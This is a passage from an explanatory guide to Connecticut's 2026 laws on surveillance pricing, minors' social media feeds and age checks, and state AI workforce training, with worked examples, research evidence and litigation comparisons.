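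None of this applies to a private company that runs plate readers for itself. Phelan told legislators that some retailers already use and share plate data to fight theft rings. Police who obtain such data must follow Public Act 26-14. The facial recognition rule requires a supermarket to post a sign at the door if it scans faces there, but it doesn't cover plate readers in the parking lot. The supermarket may also give its plate data to a federal agency in response to a subpoena, which a police department's vendor may not do.

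## Prices set from personal data

A seller that knows what its customers browse, buy and earn can charge them different prices for the same thing. Connecticut has passed two rules about this: a ban that applies to retailers and food delivery services, and a disclosure rule for businesses that use personal data to raise a price they show online. Both rules start on July 1, 2027. Section 11 of the 2026 privacy act gives an earlier date, October 1, 2026, but the legislature repealed that section before it took effect and replaced it with these rules.

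### Three versions in one session

Legislators wrote these rules three times in the spring of 2026. Public Act 26-100, which also revised the data broker rules, repealed section 11 and replaced it with a version due to take effect on February 1, 2027. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-130* (2026), formerly House Bill 5563, then repealed that version and enacted the current one. The Senate passed House Bill 5563 by 36 to 0 on May 6, according to LegiScan's *An Act Concerning Various Criminal Law And Criminal Justice Proposals* (2026), and Governor Lamont signed it on June 4. The pricing rules are easy to miss in the bill because most of it covers subjects such as criminal justice, airports and school funding.

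Published summaries give different dates. *2026 Legislative Session*, a guide from the law firm Wiggin and Dana, describes the February version. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the current rules but gives the February date. Chain Store Age's *Connecticut governor signs bill to regulate surveillance pricing* gives "July 1" without a year, so a retailer reading it in June 2026 could have thought it meant the following month. The year is 2027, as Leser (2026) confirms in *2026 Acts Affecting Business and Jobs*, a guide from the legislature's research office.

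| | 2026 privacy act, section 11 | Public Act 26-100 | Public Act 26-130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | October 1, 2026 | February 1, 2027 | July 1, 2027 |
| Status | Repealed | Repealed | Current |
| Retail sales under the ban | In person and online | In person only | In person and online |
| Private discounts on goods to win or keep a customer | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Posted discounts must go to everyone who qualifies | Yes | No such duty | No such duty |
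| Banks | Exempt | Exempt only if they meet a test on credit decisions | Same test |

### What each rule covers

*Surveillance pricing* means setting a customized price for a consumer or group of consumers, based at least partly on personal data collected through technology such as cameras, sensors or device tracking. The seller may collect the data itself or buy it. For example, a car dealer practices surveillance pricing if he buys a customer's browsing history and uses it to add $500 to the price, but not if he raises the price because the customer's watch suggests she can afford more.

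The original act applied the disclosure rule to a *price setting device*, meaning any automated or programmed process that uses a consumer's personal data to set a price. The current version replaces this term with *surveillance pricing*, which it uses for both rules. A business therefore can't avoid the disclosure by having an employee read a customer's profile and choose the price by hand.

A *discounted price* must be verifiably lower than the *bona fide market price*, the price the seller has regularly advertised to the public for "a reasonably substantial period of time". The act does not specify how long that is.

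The ban applies to sellers of goods, including grocery stores, and to companies such as Instacart that handle online orders or deliveries for food retailers. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that goods include digital goods, so a website that sells e-books is probably covered. Disclosing surveillance pricing does not exempt these businesses from the ban.

Hotels, ride-hailing companies and other businesses that sell only services may still personalize their prices. If they do so for any reason other than to give a discount, and they show the price online, they must add the words "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", or something very similar, where the average consumer will readily see them. They must also tell consumers about their rights under the CTDPA. They do not need the disclosure if the price is the bona fide market price. A hair salon that quotes personalized prices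 only in person falls outside both rules.

The disclosure rule has a drafting problem because the act defines the bona fide market price as one advertised by a retail seller or food delivery service, while the rule matters mainly to other businesses. Under a literal reading, a hotel has no bona fide market price, so it can't prove that a personalized rate is a discount and might have to announce an increase on a room it had made cheaper. A court would probably use the hotel's regular advertised rate, but the legislature could easily fix the definition before July.

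### Exceptions and exemptions

Under the exceptions to the ban, retailers and food delivery services may still:

- charge different prices because their costs differ, for example for a longer delivery
- change prices over time as supply and demand change
- offer a discount on posted terms that anyone can meet, such as joining a mailing list
- offer a discount to a broad group, such as veterans, students or residents of an area
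- give discounts through a loyalty program that customers have chosen to join
- offer a consumer a discount to win, keep or regain their business, or to sell them another item
- correct a pricing error, or reset a price after an outage.

Price differences based on cost or timing must be "justifiable", a term the act does not define. For discounts that depend on posted terms, group membership or a loyalty program, the seller must prominently post the discount, the resulting price and the terms on its website. This duty appears only in the enacted text's paragraph on those three kinds of discount, so a seller apparently doesn't have to post the discounts it offers to win or keep individual customers. The Future of Privacy Forum, however, describes posting as a condition of every exception.

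Insurers are exempt from both rules. As first passed, the act also exempted banks and many other financial firms outright. The current version instead exempts anyone who can show that they base their credit terms, or their refusals to lend or do business, on credit reports or on factors that federal lending law allows. Its wording exempts the whole business, so a furniture store that uses credit reports for its store card could claim to be exempt when it prices a sofa. A court should probably limit the exemption to credit decisions.

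### Three ordinary cases

Suppose Priya orders groceries through a delivery app in August 2027. Most customers would pay $80 for her basket, but the company's software has inferred from her browsing that she rarely compares prices, so it charges her $86. This is illegal even if the company discloses it. If the company charged the extra $6 because her delivery was nine miles instead of two, it could rely on the exception for costs, as long as the longer trip cost about $6 more.

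Priya's supermarket sells coffee for $10, or $8 to members of its loyalty program. This is allowed if she chose to join and the store has posted the offer and its terms online. The store could also send her a private coupon for $7 because her purchases suggest she is about to switch to a competitor. That coupon is an offer to keep a customer, so the store doesn't have to post it or give it to anyone else.

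After a concert, Priya requests a ride that normally costs $20. Demand is high, and the app quotes $32 to everyone who wants the same trip. The ban does not apply to ride-hailing. The company probably does not have to disclose anything either, because the increase comes from demand and not from Priya's data. However, the app uses her location, which is personal data, to calculate the fare. The act presents supply and demand as an exception to the ban, but the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, analyzing the nearly identical February version, treated it as a limit on what counts as surveillance pricing. On that reading, the exception applies to the disclosure rule too.

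If the company charges Priya $35 because she has accepted high fares before, it must show the disclosure. The required sentence does not include the amount her data added, so she could easily think her data added the whole $15 above the normal fare, when it added only $3.

### A high list price with private discounts

A store could get much the same result as surveillance pricing by raising its advertised price and then giving discounts to selected customers. Suppose a store sells detergent for $10 to 100 regular customers and takes in $1,000. It raises the advertised price to $13 and keeps it there for six months. It then uses personal data to send private offers of $10 to 60 customers and $9 to another 20 who shop around. The last 20 get no offer because the store expects them to pay $13 anyway. If everyone still buys, the store takes in $1,040.

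The store has used personal data to decide who pays $3 more, but it has probably complied with the ban because those customers are paying the advertised price and everyone else is getting a discount. Grace Gedye, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, identified this weakness in the organization's *statement on the signing of Connecticut's surveillance pricing bill into law*. She said that businesses may think they can personalize prices as long as they raise list prices first.

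The Attorney General could argue that $13 is not a bona fide price. That argument would be strong if the store had advertised the price for only a week, or if almost nobody had paid it. It would be much weaker if a fifth of customers had paid it for six months. The definition resembles the Federal Trade Commission's guides on deceptive price comparisons, which warn sellers against inflating a price just to make a later reduction look larger.

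The original section 11 would have made this scheme illegal. It allowed sellers to offer private discounts to keep a customer, but only on services, so a store selling detergent would have had to post its terms and offer the discount to everyone who met them. Public Act 26-100 removed that protection, and Public Act 26-130 did not restore it. Consumer Reports wants the legislature to require sellers to disclose discounts and their terms, and to make sure that every eligible consumer can get them, which would restore much of the original rule.

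The current ban still gives shoppers some protection, because a store can't use their data to charge them more than its publicly advertised price. Competitors can see that price too. A store that advertises detergent at $13 while the shop across the street charges $10 may lose more customers than its private offers bring back.

### How common the practice is

Evidence that sellers can personalize prices is much stronger than evidence of how often they do. In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff reported that the pricing and data firms they studied worked with at least 250 clients, including grocery and clothing retailers. The report used hypothetical examples to protect confidential information, so it did not show how many of those clients charged individual customers different prices.

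Consumer Reports and two partner organizations tested Instacart's prices by having nearly 400 volunteers shop for the same basket of groceries at the same time. The results, published in December 2025, showed that people were paying different prices for the same products from the same store. The gap was as high as 23 percent for some products, and the groups estimated that such differences could cost a family more than $1,200 a year.

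The test showed that prices differed, but the differences may not have come from personal data. A company that assigns prices at random to see how shoppers respond is not using personal data to set them, so even large differences could fall outside Connecticut's ban. Food Trade News' *Connecticut Becomes Second State to Restrict Dynamic Pricing* (2026) reported that companies involved in recent pricing controversies denied using sensitive personal characteristics. Even if true, those denials would not show that the companies had complied with Connecticut's rules, which also cover ordinary data such as browsing history.

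Instacart soon ended the program that showed shoppers different prices. It told Consumer Reports that grocers and food brands could still test different promotions and discounts on its platform, and Connecticut's exceptions will allow many of these.

Consumer Reports also investigated the supermarket chain Kroger and found that it kept profiles of individual shoppers, with inferences about their income, education and family size. One shopper who requested their data received 62 pages. A store could use such profiles to judge who needs a coupon and who will pay full price, but keeping them does not prove that the store uses them to set prices.

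### Objections, and New York's disclosure law

Food Trade News expects little to change for supermarkets in the near term, because most of them rely on ordinary promotions, loyalty programs and digital coupons. If that is right, the ban will not cost them much, and their customers will gain little at first. The main benefit would be to keep price increases aimed at individual shoppers from becoming common.

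CBIA said it had worked with legislators to avoid unintended consequences in the 2026 privacy act, though the final bill did not fully address its members' concerns. The later changes gave sellers more time and more freedom to offer discounts. Personalized discounts do not always go to the poorest customers, although the usual argument for allowing them is that they let people with less money pay less. A seller's software looks for customers who are likely to leave, and someone with little money and no car may have nowhere else to shop.

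Privacy advocates wanted a stricter law. *Connecticut Is Second State to Enact Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that surveillance pricing makes goods less affordable, exploits people when they are most vulnerable and can discriminate by race. EPIC still considers Connecticut's law better than Maryland's, which was signed in April 2026 and was due to take effect on October 1. Maryland's law covers only food retailers and delivery services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

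Connecticut's disclosure rule is similar to New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which has been in force since November 2025. New York requires businesses to state that an algorithm set the price using the customer's personal data. The National Retail Federation sued to block the law, arguing that it forced retailers to make a misleading statement that would put customers off ordinary discounts. A federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025, finding that the required statement was factual and uncontroversial.

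Connecticut avoids part of the federation's objection by exempting discounts, but it requires businesses to say that the price went up, while New York requires them to disclose only how they set it. If the faulty definition of market price forced a hotel to post Connecticut's sentence on a reduced rate, the statement would be false, and the hotel would have a stronger free speech claim than the New York retailers had.

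In June 2026, New York's legislators went beyond disclosure and passed the One Fair Price Act, which would ban retailers from using personal data to customize prices. The ban would start six months after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, according to the Connecticut Food Association's *CT Becomes 2nd State to Regulate Dynamic Pricing*. New York's legislators were also considering a bill to stop food retailers and pharmacies from using electronic shelf labels. Connecticut's pricing rules do not restrict these labels, so a store may change its shelf prices with demand during the day, as long as it doesn't use shoppers' personal data to set them.

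## Minors on social media

From 2028, section 39 of the AI act will require social media companies to get a parent's agreement before they use personal data to choose what a user under 18 sees next. Until then, Connecticut teenagers rely mainly on the CTDPA, whose rules on minors became much stricter on July 1, 2026.

Governor Lamont and Attorney General Tong proposed the feed rules on January 28, 2026, modeling them on laws in New York, California and Utah, according to the Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont and Attorney General Tong Announce Legislation* (2026). The earlier version, House Bill 5037, already had the one-hour limit on feeds and the 2028 start date, as the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research (2026) explained in March. News 12 reported that the delay gives platforms time to prepare. The clean-up act that changed the data broker and pricing rules seems to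 have left section 39 unchanged. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning the Department of Consumer Protection's Recommendations* (2026) lists replacements for sections 1 and 33 of the AI act, but none for section 39.

### Which platforms must comply

As enacted, Section 39 applies to any website or app that recommends, selects or ranks text, images or videos from its users as a significant part of its service. TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Reddit do this, but Netflix doesn't because its users don't supply the shows. The section exempts government platforms, those that mainly help people sell goods, and those that schools use only for education under a student data contract.

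Connecticut set no minimum size for platforms. New York's rules exempt most platforms with fewer than 5 million monthly users or fewer than 20,000 monthly users who are minors, according to Davis Polk (2026). A Connecticut hobby forum with 3,000 members would have to comply if it ranked posts by what each member had clicked before. Ranking posts the same way for everyone might not fully exempt the forum, because the definition of a platform doesn't mention personalization. In that case, the forum would have no personalized feed to restrict, but it would still have to show minors a health warning.

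| Duty from January 1, 2028 | Whom it protects | What a parent can change |
|---|---|---|
| No personalized feed without an age check or a parent's consent | Minors | Can agree to the feed |
| Personalized feed limited to one hour a day | Minors | Can set another limit |
| No notifications about personalized recommendations from 9 p.m. to 8 a.m. Eastern time | Minors | Can set other hours |
| Only connected users can see the account's posts, reply or send messages | Minors | Can require this setting |
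| No "sensitive content" | Minors | No procedure in the act |
| Health warning every day | Anyone the platform has not reasonably determined to be an adult | Nothing |

Some guides treat January 1 as the act's last compliance date, but platforms' first yearly figures are due two months later.

### How a platform determines age

A platform must use "commercially reasonable and technically feasible methods" to find out whether a user is a minor, but the act doesn't list any. A company could check an identity document, estimate age from a selfie, or infer it from other evidence, such as an account opened 20 years ago. Asking for a date of birth is probably not enough for a large company that already has better tools, but the act doesn't settle this or direct any agency to write rules on it.

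If the check shows that the user is an adult, the platform can personalize the feed. If it shows that the user is a minor, the platform first needs verifiable consent from a parent or guardian. If the platform has made a proper attempt and still can't tell, it must presume that the user is an adult until it actually learns that the user is under 18.

Under the presumption, platforms can personalize feeds for people they cannot verify as adults, but they must first try to determine each person's age. When the industry group NetChoice (2026) asked Lamont to veto the bill, it incorrectly told him that platforms could not personalize these people's feeds.

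The presumption applies only to the feed rule. A platform must show the health warning to everyone except users it has reasonably determined to be adults, so a 40-year-old whose age it can't establish will get a full feed and a daily warning. The notification and default-setting rules protect every user under 18 and have no exception for honest mistakes. Under a literal reading, a platform breaks them if it takes a 16-year-old for an adult and sends a recommendation at 10 p.m. A court might reasonably extend the presumption to these rules, since the platform would have done everything the act requires.

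### A 15-year-old's first day

In January 2028, Owen, a 15-year-old in Stamford, opens an account on a video app and enters his real date of birth. The company now knows that he is a minor and doesn't need to check further. He doesn't need a parent's permission to have an account, and the company must not give him worse service because of the feed restrictions, except where compliance requires it.

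The first time a minor opens a social media app each day, a warning fills at least three-quarters of the screen for 30 seconds and can't be dismissed. The warning says that the Surgeon General has linked social media to significant mental health harms and that social media "has not been proven safe for young users".

A boy's mother has not yet agreed to a personalized feed, so the app prompts him to choose accounts to follow and shows him their posts. He can search for videos, watch the next one in a creator's series and exchange private messages. The app can also show him the most popular videos in the country, because that list doesn't depend on anything about him. It can't recommend more basketball clips because he spends a long time on them.

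That afternoon the app asks his mother for consent. The act doesn't define "verifiable consent", but companies will probably borrow methods from the federal children's privacy rules, such as checking a payment card or an identity document. If she agrees, Owen gets a personalized feed for up to an hour a day, a limit she can raise or lower. When the time is up, he can keep watching the accounts he follows for as long as he likes.

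Connecticut's night rule covers only notifications about personalized recommendations. At 9:30 p.m., an app may not notify a minor about a recommended video, but it may still send a notification about a friend's message. The rule does not apply during school hours, so the app may send recommendations during class. California's law restricts notifications during school hours as well as at night, according to Sizzltek Wiki's *Social media age verification laws in the United States*.

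After three hours of use in one day, Owen sees a smaller warning, which he can close, and it returns after each further hour.

Owen might instead have claimed to be 19. If the app estimated his age from a selfie, he would have had a fair chance of passing. In tests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2024, even good software was off by about three years on average. He would then have had an adult's feed until the company learned his real age, perhaps from his mother.

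### Loose ends in the default settings

It isn't clear whether Owen could make his account public himself. Tong's office has said that changing the defaults requires a parent's consent. But the act separately lets parents require the private setting, a power they would hardly need if minors couldn't change it without consent. A lawyer for a teenager or a platform could argue that "default" has its ordinary meaning and that minors can change the setting until a parent objects.

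The block on sensitive content may add little. The act defines this content as whatever the platform considers a breach of its own community standards, and platforms usually remove that material for everyone. A company that wanted to show teenagers extreme dieting videos could permit them in its standards.

Each yearly report covers the previous calendar year, so the one due in March 2028 will describe 2027, before platforms had to seek consent or apply the defaults. The first useful figures will come in 2029. Platforms must also report consent as a share of all their Connecticut users, not of minors, although *Attorney General Tong to Big Tech* (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the reports as counting minors. A platform with 500,000 Connecticut users, including 50,000 minors, would report 4 percent if it obtained consent for 20,000 minors, even though the parents of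 40 percent of its minors had agreed. Average daily use is the exception, because platforms must break it down by age and hour.

### Data rules already in force

By October 1, 2026, the Connecticut Data Privacy Act (CTDPA) already banned companies from selling the personal data of people aged 13 to 17 or using it for targeted advertising. Before July 2026, the ban covered only those aged 13 to 15, and companies could still use or sell their data with their consent, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research. Now the ban applies even if the teenager or a parent consents.

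The ban on targeted advertising is narrow because the CTDPA has long defined the term as choosing ads based on a person's activity across unaffiliated websites and apps. A video app can apparently still show Owen ads for basketball shoes based on what he watches on the app itself.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 25-113* (2025) also tightened the rules for online services whose operators know that a user is under 18, or willfully disregard it. These services may not:

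- use a design feature to significantly increase, sustain or extend a minor's use
- collect a minor's precise location unless the service strictly needs it, and then only while showing a signal
- let adults send unsolicited messages to minors they aren't connected with, unless someone changes the default
- profile a minor for a major decision, such as one on education or health care, unless the service reasonably needs to and the minor consents (or a parent, for a child under 13).

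Operators must use reasonable care to protect minors from foreseeable harms, which since July have included physical violence, serious harassment and sexual exploitation. Minors can have a social media platform hide their account within 15 business days and delete it within 45, though the platform can extend the deletion deadline by another 45. Parents can request this for children under 16, and the platform can't require them to open their own account.

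The 2025 amendments gave social media platforms until October 1, 2026, to set up an online safety center and adopt a policy for handling reports of cyberbullying. The center had to include mental health resources and explain how to report abuse.

The ban on design features that prolong use could be the most powerful of these rules. JD Supra's *Connecticut Signals Heightened Enforcement of Minors’ Data Privacy* lists autoplay, infinite scroll, streaks and notifications meant to draw users back as features at risk. The ban arguably covers personalized feeds too, since companies build them largely to keep people watching. If so, these feeds have been illegal for known minors since July 2026, even with a parent's consent. Section 39 would then make little sense, because it lets parents approve the same feeds from 2028. Platforms will argue that this later and more specific law shows that the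 legislature never meant to ban personalized feeds outright. That argument is good, but it wouldn't protect autoplay or streaks, which section 39 doesn't mention.

According to Bloomberg Law's *Minors' Data Protection Drives Connecticut Privacy Enforcement* (2026), Tong's office issued two violation notices in about the first 16 months after the minors' provisions took effect in October 2024, and relied more on requests for information because the problems are complex. By July 2026 it was investigating Roblox and TikTok and had sued Meta, alleging that the company deliberately designed Instagram to addict young people. A New Mexico jury had recently imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta over similar claims.

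### Do limits help teenagers?

The closest test of a one-hour limit is a Canadian randomized trial by Davis and Goldfield (2025). They studied 220 people aged 17 to 25 who had symptoms of emotional distress. Half limited social media on their phones to an hour a day for three weeks, and half carried on as usual. Depression, anxiety and fear of missing out fell more in the first group, whose members also slept more. Most participants were older than the teenagers whom Connecticut's rules protect, and the limit covered all social media use, not only personalized feeds. Participants also knew which group they were in, which can influence how people report their feelings.

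Schmidt-Persson and colleagues (2024) included younger children. They randomly assigned half of 89 Danish families, with 181 children and teenagers in total, to cut leisure screen time to three hours a week or less for two weeks. The children's scores for behavioral difficulties improved by about half a standard deviation more than those of children in the other families, a moderate effect. This limit was far more drastic than anything in section 39, and the parents followed it too.

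Larger studies of adults have found much smaller effects. Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users to deactivate their accounts before the 2020 election, some for six weeks and others for one. The longer break improved a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. The Facebook effect would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The Instagram effect seemed to come mainly from women under 25, so the average may understate the benefit for some younger users.

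Other studies found no significant effect. Lemahieu and colleagues (2025) combined ten studies with 4,674 participants and found that giving up social media had no significant effect on positive emotions, negative emotions or life satisfaction. Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 30 English schools. Those at schools that restricted phones had no better mental well-being than the others, and they didn't use their phones less overall. Pupils who spent more time on phones and social media reported worse well-being, but this kind of comparison can't show which caused the other.

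The best evidence on feeds comes from an experiment by Guess and colleagues (2023) on more than 40,000 adults. Facebook and Instagram users who saw posts in chronological order for three months spent much less time on the platforms than those with the usual algorithm, but they saw more posts from untrustworthy sources. Owen might therefore spend less time on an app without a personalized feed, though the posts he sees won't necessarily be better.

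There is less research on notifications. Fitz and colleagues (2019) assigned 237 smartphone users in India to different notification schedules for two weeks. People who received their notifications in three daily batches felt better and more attentive, while those who got none were more anxious. Dekker and colleagues (2024) found that turning notifications off for a week didn't reduce screen time. Neither experiment tested an overnight block for teenagers.

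Default limits work only if teenagers can't easily ignore them. In 2023, TikTok gave users under 18 a default limit of 60 minutes a day, but they could continue by entering a passcode. According to internal documents made public in a Kentucky lawsuit, average use in the company's test fell only from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. Connecticut's limit should reduce use more if platforms enforce it and only parents can raise it.

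A trial in Bradford, England, is much closer to Connecticut's rules. Researchers planned for about 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 to take part from autumn 2026, with half limited to an hour of social media a day and no use from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. They expect results in 2027, before Connecticut's rules start. For now, the evidence makes a modest benefit for distressed teenagers plausible, but it doesn't show that the law will noticeably improve the average teenager's mental health.

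### Objections and replies

NetChoice argues that deciding which posts to show is a form of editing, which the First Amendment protects, and relies on the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*. The Court treated some feeds as the platforms' own expression, but it expressly did not decide whether the same is true of an algorithm that responds only to users' behavior and ignores the platform's content standards. Most feeds both predict what will keep someone watching and demote posts that break the platform's rules. Connecticut can reply that section 39 leaves platforms free to remove anything they find objectionable, and that a teenager can still find any post by searching for it or following its author.

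Teenagers also have their own right to receive information. A teenager whose parents refuse consent, or for whom asking would be risky, loses a common way to find people with similar interests or problems. This loss is much smaller than under laws that require parents to approve the account itself.

The health warning is probably the easiest part of section 39 to attack. Governments can generally require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the burden isn't undue. NetChoice says the link between social media and poor mental health is contested. The warning is worded more carefully than NetChoice suggests, because it acknowledges benefits and says only that social media is "associated" with harm. Its size is harder to defend. NetChoice points out that a federal appeals court rejected a San Francisco warning about sugary drinks that would have covered 20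 percent of an advertisement, while Connecticut's will cover at least 75 percent of a screen. A California law due to start in January 2027 has the same wording, but it requires the large 30-second version only for people who have used a platform for three hours. Connecticut would have to justify showing it to a teenager who is checking one message.

The age check affects adults too, since a platform has to try to tell them apart from minors. NetChoice says that some adults will avoid lawful speech rather than give up their anonymity. But the act doesn't require anyone to show an identity document, and an adult whom the platform can't classify keeps the full feed. The burden will depend on which methods companies choose. If they infer age from old accounts, most adults may never notice, but requiring them to upload a selfie or a license would be much more intrusive.

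NetChoice also warns that age checks make companies collect more sensitive data, including from children. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which a vendor had handled for age-related appeals. Connecticut forbids platforms to use age-check data for any other purpose and requires them to delete it immediately after trying to determine a user's age, unless another law requires them to keep it. Platforms can presumably keep the result, such as "over 18", because otherwise they would have to repeat the check at every visit. Immediate deletion greatly reduces the risk, but users can't easily confirm that it happened.

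### Cases in other states

Courts have disagreed about similar laws, partly because the laws differ.

| State | What the law does | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| California | Requires a parent's consent for personalized feeds | Appeals court let the feed rule stand in September 2025 but blocked a default that hid "like" counts |
| Virginia | Limits users under 16 to an hour a day on each platform unless a parent changes it | Federal judge blocked it in February 2026 |
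| Colorado | Makes platforms show minors notices about social media's effects | Federal judge blocked it in November 2025 |
| Florida | Bans accounts for children under 14 on certain platforms and requires consent at 14 and 15 | Appeals court allowed enforcement in November 2025 during the case |
| Mississippi | Requires age checks for all users and consent for minors | Supreme Court let it take effect in August 2025 during the case |
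| Arkansas, Louisiana, Ohio | Require age checks or a parent's consent for accounts | NetChoice won permanent injunctions |

California's case matters most for Connecticut because the two states' feed rules are so similar. The appeals court found that NetChoice could not show, on behalf of all its members, that every personalized feed was expressive, so individual companies could still bring their own challenges. The court also declined to rule on age checks, which California doesn't require until January 2027. Sidley's *Trending Issues in State AI Regulation* (2026) reported at midyear that a federal district court had recently refused to block the law and that the state was still writing its rules.

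Other parts of the California litigation are less encouraging for Connecticut. In December 2024 the district court blocked California's limits on notification hours and its requirement to publish figures on minors' use. The court reasoned that the notification limits did not cover other distracting apps and that publishing the figures would not reduce anyone's use. Connecticut's law has versions of both provisions. Its one-hour default also resembles the Virginia rule, but it applies only to the personalized feed rather than the whole platform.

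New York has issued its rules, and its law takes effect 180 days after the rules become final. Neither Sidley nor Davis Polk mentions a lawsuit challenging the law.

The Supreme Court has not decided whether any of these social media laws is constitutional. In June 2025 it upheld age checks for sexually explicit websites, citing the need to shield children from such material, as Connecticut Public reported. That decision gives Connecticut limited support, because most of what teenagers see on social media is lawful for them. In the Mississippi case, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional, though he agreed to let it take effect for now.

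Nobody appears to have challenged section 39 so far. NetChoice told Lamont that signing the bill would expose Connecticut to the same kind of litigation, but a court might consider a lawsuit premature while the rules are more than a year away. When a case comes, it will go to federal courts in the Second Circuit, which don't have to follow any of the rulings in the table.

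## AI training, education and layoff reporting

Most of the AI act's workforce measures assign tasks to state agencies, schools and colleges. Nearly all of the measures began in July 2026 or will begin in 2027. The main exception is section 26. Since October 1, it has required employers that file a federal notice of a large layoff to tell Connecticut's Labor Department whether the layoff is related to AI or another technological change.

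| Section took effect | Who must act | What they must do | Section |
|---|---|---|---|
| On approval, in May 2026 | University of Connecticut | Study AI's effect on jobs and report by January 1, 2027 | 29 |
| July 1, 2026 | Board of Regents for Higher Education | Establish the AI Academy by December 31, 2026 | 17 |
| July 1, 2026 | State technology talent committee | Develop AI training programs by July 1, 2027 | 24 |
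| July 1, 2026 | Teacher preparation programs | Teach computer science | 27 |
| July 1, 2026 | Office of Higher Education | Coordinate AI research and training among colleges | 31 |
| July 1, 2026 | Public schools | Include AI in computer science | 34 |
| October 1, 2026 | Employers that file federal layoff notices | Answer the question about AI | 26 |
| October 1, 2026 | State treasurer | Tell families with baby bonds about the academy | 30 |
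| January 1, 2027 | Three state agencies and the home-visiting programs | Tell other groups about the academy | 19–22 |

### The Connecticut AI Academy

The academy that the Board of Regents must establish under the act largely expands one that already exists. Charter Oak State College, the state's public online college, launched it with Google in January 2025. Connecticut Public's *CT launches free AI academy to address workforce demands* (2025) described a month of free training in generative AI and called the academy common ground between Senator Maroney and Governor Lamont, who disagreed about regulation. Residents 18 and older could earn a Google AI Essentials certificate, according to Charter Oak State College.

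The college's provost, David Ferreira, had expected about 1,000 people to enroll, but 1,700 asked to join in the first two weeks, according to Government Technology's *Connecticut Colleges Add AI Degrees, Certificates to Meet Demand*. By the article's count, 3,500 people have finished, or roughly one Connecticut adult in 800. The figure doesn't show how many people dropped out or whether those who finished found better jobs.

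In March 2026, two months before Lamont signed the act, Charter Oak State College (2026) announced courses for small businesses and school districts, which it developed with the Business-Higher Education Forum and Axim Collaborative. The school courses cover planning and policy rather than particular software, so that a district can keep its policy when it changes tools, according to CT by the Numbers' *Charter Oak State College, Collaborates to Expand AI Academy for Small Businesses*.

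Under the text the Connecticut General Assembly enacted, the academy, which began with adults, must also offer courses for people aged 13 to 20. It must create courses that the Labor Department can use in its training programs, and work with companies to train people who already have jobs. The Board of Regents and the college must develop certificates and badges for people who complete courses.

The act sets no budget for any of this. Some money could come from a state account for computer science education, which can accept private donations and which section 23 opened to workforce programs. Connecticut has also joined RAISE US, a group that is starting with more than $500 million for education and training, according to the Associated Press' *CT among first states in group trying to preserve jobs* (2026). That sum is for all of the group's work, not just its work in Connecticut.

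From January 1, 2027, the Labor Department must tell everyone who claims unemployment benefits about the academy. The Secretary of the State must tell small businesses, the Department of Housing must work with housing authorities to inform residents, and home-visiting programs must inform the parents of infants and young children they serve. The treasurer's duty began three months earlier and covers families in the baby bond program, which invests money for children born into low-income households. Those families can hear about the existing courses while the Board of Regents finishes setting up the new academy.

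The notice to unemployment claimants will probably matter most, because it reaches people who are looking for work. But the academy teaches online, and some claimants lack a good internet connection. A working group created by the act has until February 1, 2027, to propose a plan for reaching people without high-speed access.

### Do short AI courses help workers?

Nobody appears to have measured whether the academy's graduates earn more than similar people who didn't attend. Research on other programs suggests that a short course can help people use AI but is unlikely to raise their pay much.

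Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) tested brief AI training in an experiment with 758 management consultants. Some worked without AI, some used GPT-4, and some used GPT-4 after a short introduction to writing prompts. On tasks that suited the model, both AI groups did much better work than the group without AI, and the training added only a little. They also set a business problem they expected the model to get wrong. About 84 percent of the consultants without AI solved it, compared with 70 percent of those with AI and 60 percent of those with AI and training. Models have improved a lot since then, but a course that teaches people to write prompts but doesn't teach them to check the answers could still make them do worse on some tasks.

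Certificates may have some value apart from the teaching. Athey and Palikot (2024) ran an experiment with more than 800,000 people who had recently finished technology or business courses on Coursera, the website that hosts Google AI Essentials. They encouraged a randomly chosen group to share their certificates and made it easier to do so. They checked about 40,000 LinkedIn profiles a year later and found that the encouraged group was 6 percent more likely to report a new job. Since everyone had completed a course, the experiment measured the value of displaying a certificate, not of the teaching. Most participants also lived in developing countries, where an American company's certificate may count for more than it does in Connecticut.

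In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations in late 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official pay records. Many employers had encouraged staff to use chatbots and offered training, and both steps increased use. Workers saved about 3 percent of their time on average, but the researchers found no significant effect on earnings or hours and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. These results may understate what current models can do for a trained worker, and they are limited evidence about people without jobs.

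Longer programs have a better record. Katz and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomized trials of programs that prepare low-wage workers for jobs in a particular industry and found earnings gains of 12 to 34 percent. Those programs screened applicants, gave them much more training and helped them find work.

An introductory course probably won't lead an office clerk who loses her job to software into a new career, but it might help her use AI tools at her next workplace. The state could test whether the academy helps by sending an extra reminder about it to a random half of unemployment claimants and comparing the two groups' later earnings. This would be fairly cheap because the Labor Department already collects wage records. Section 17 doesn't require the academy to follow up on its students.

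### AI in schools

Section 34 includes AI, programming and "emerging technologies" in the computer science that public schools must teach, but it doesn't specify hours, grade levels or a test. A district could therefore argue that it had complied whether it offered a full course on how models work or spent a week on chatbots in seventh grade.

The rules for training new teachers are weaker. Under section 27, teacher preparation programs must cover computer science, and this instruction "may include" the responsible use of emerging technologies. The section doesn't mention AI by name. New teachers could therefore have to teach AI without having studied it in their preparation program.

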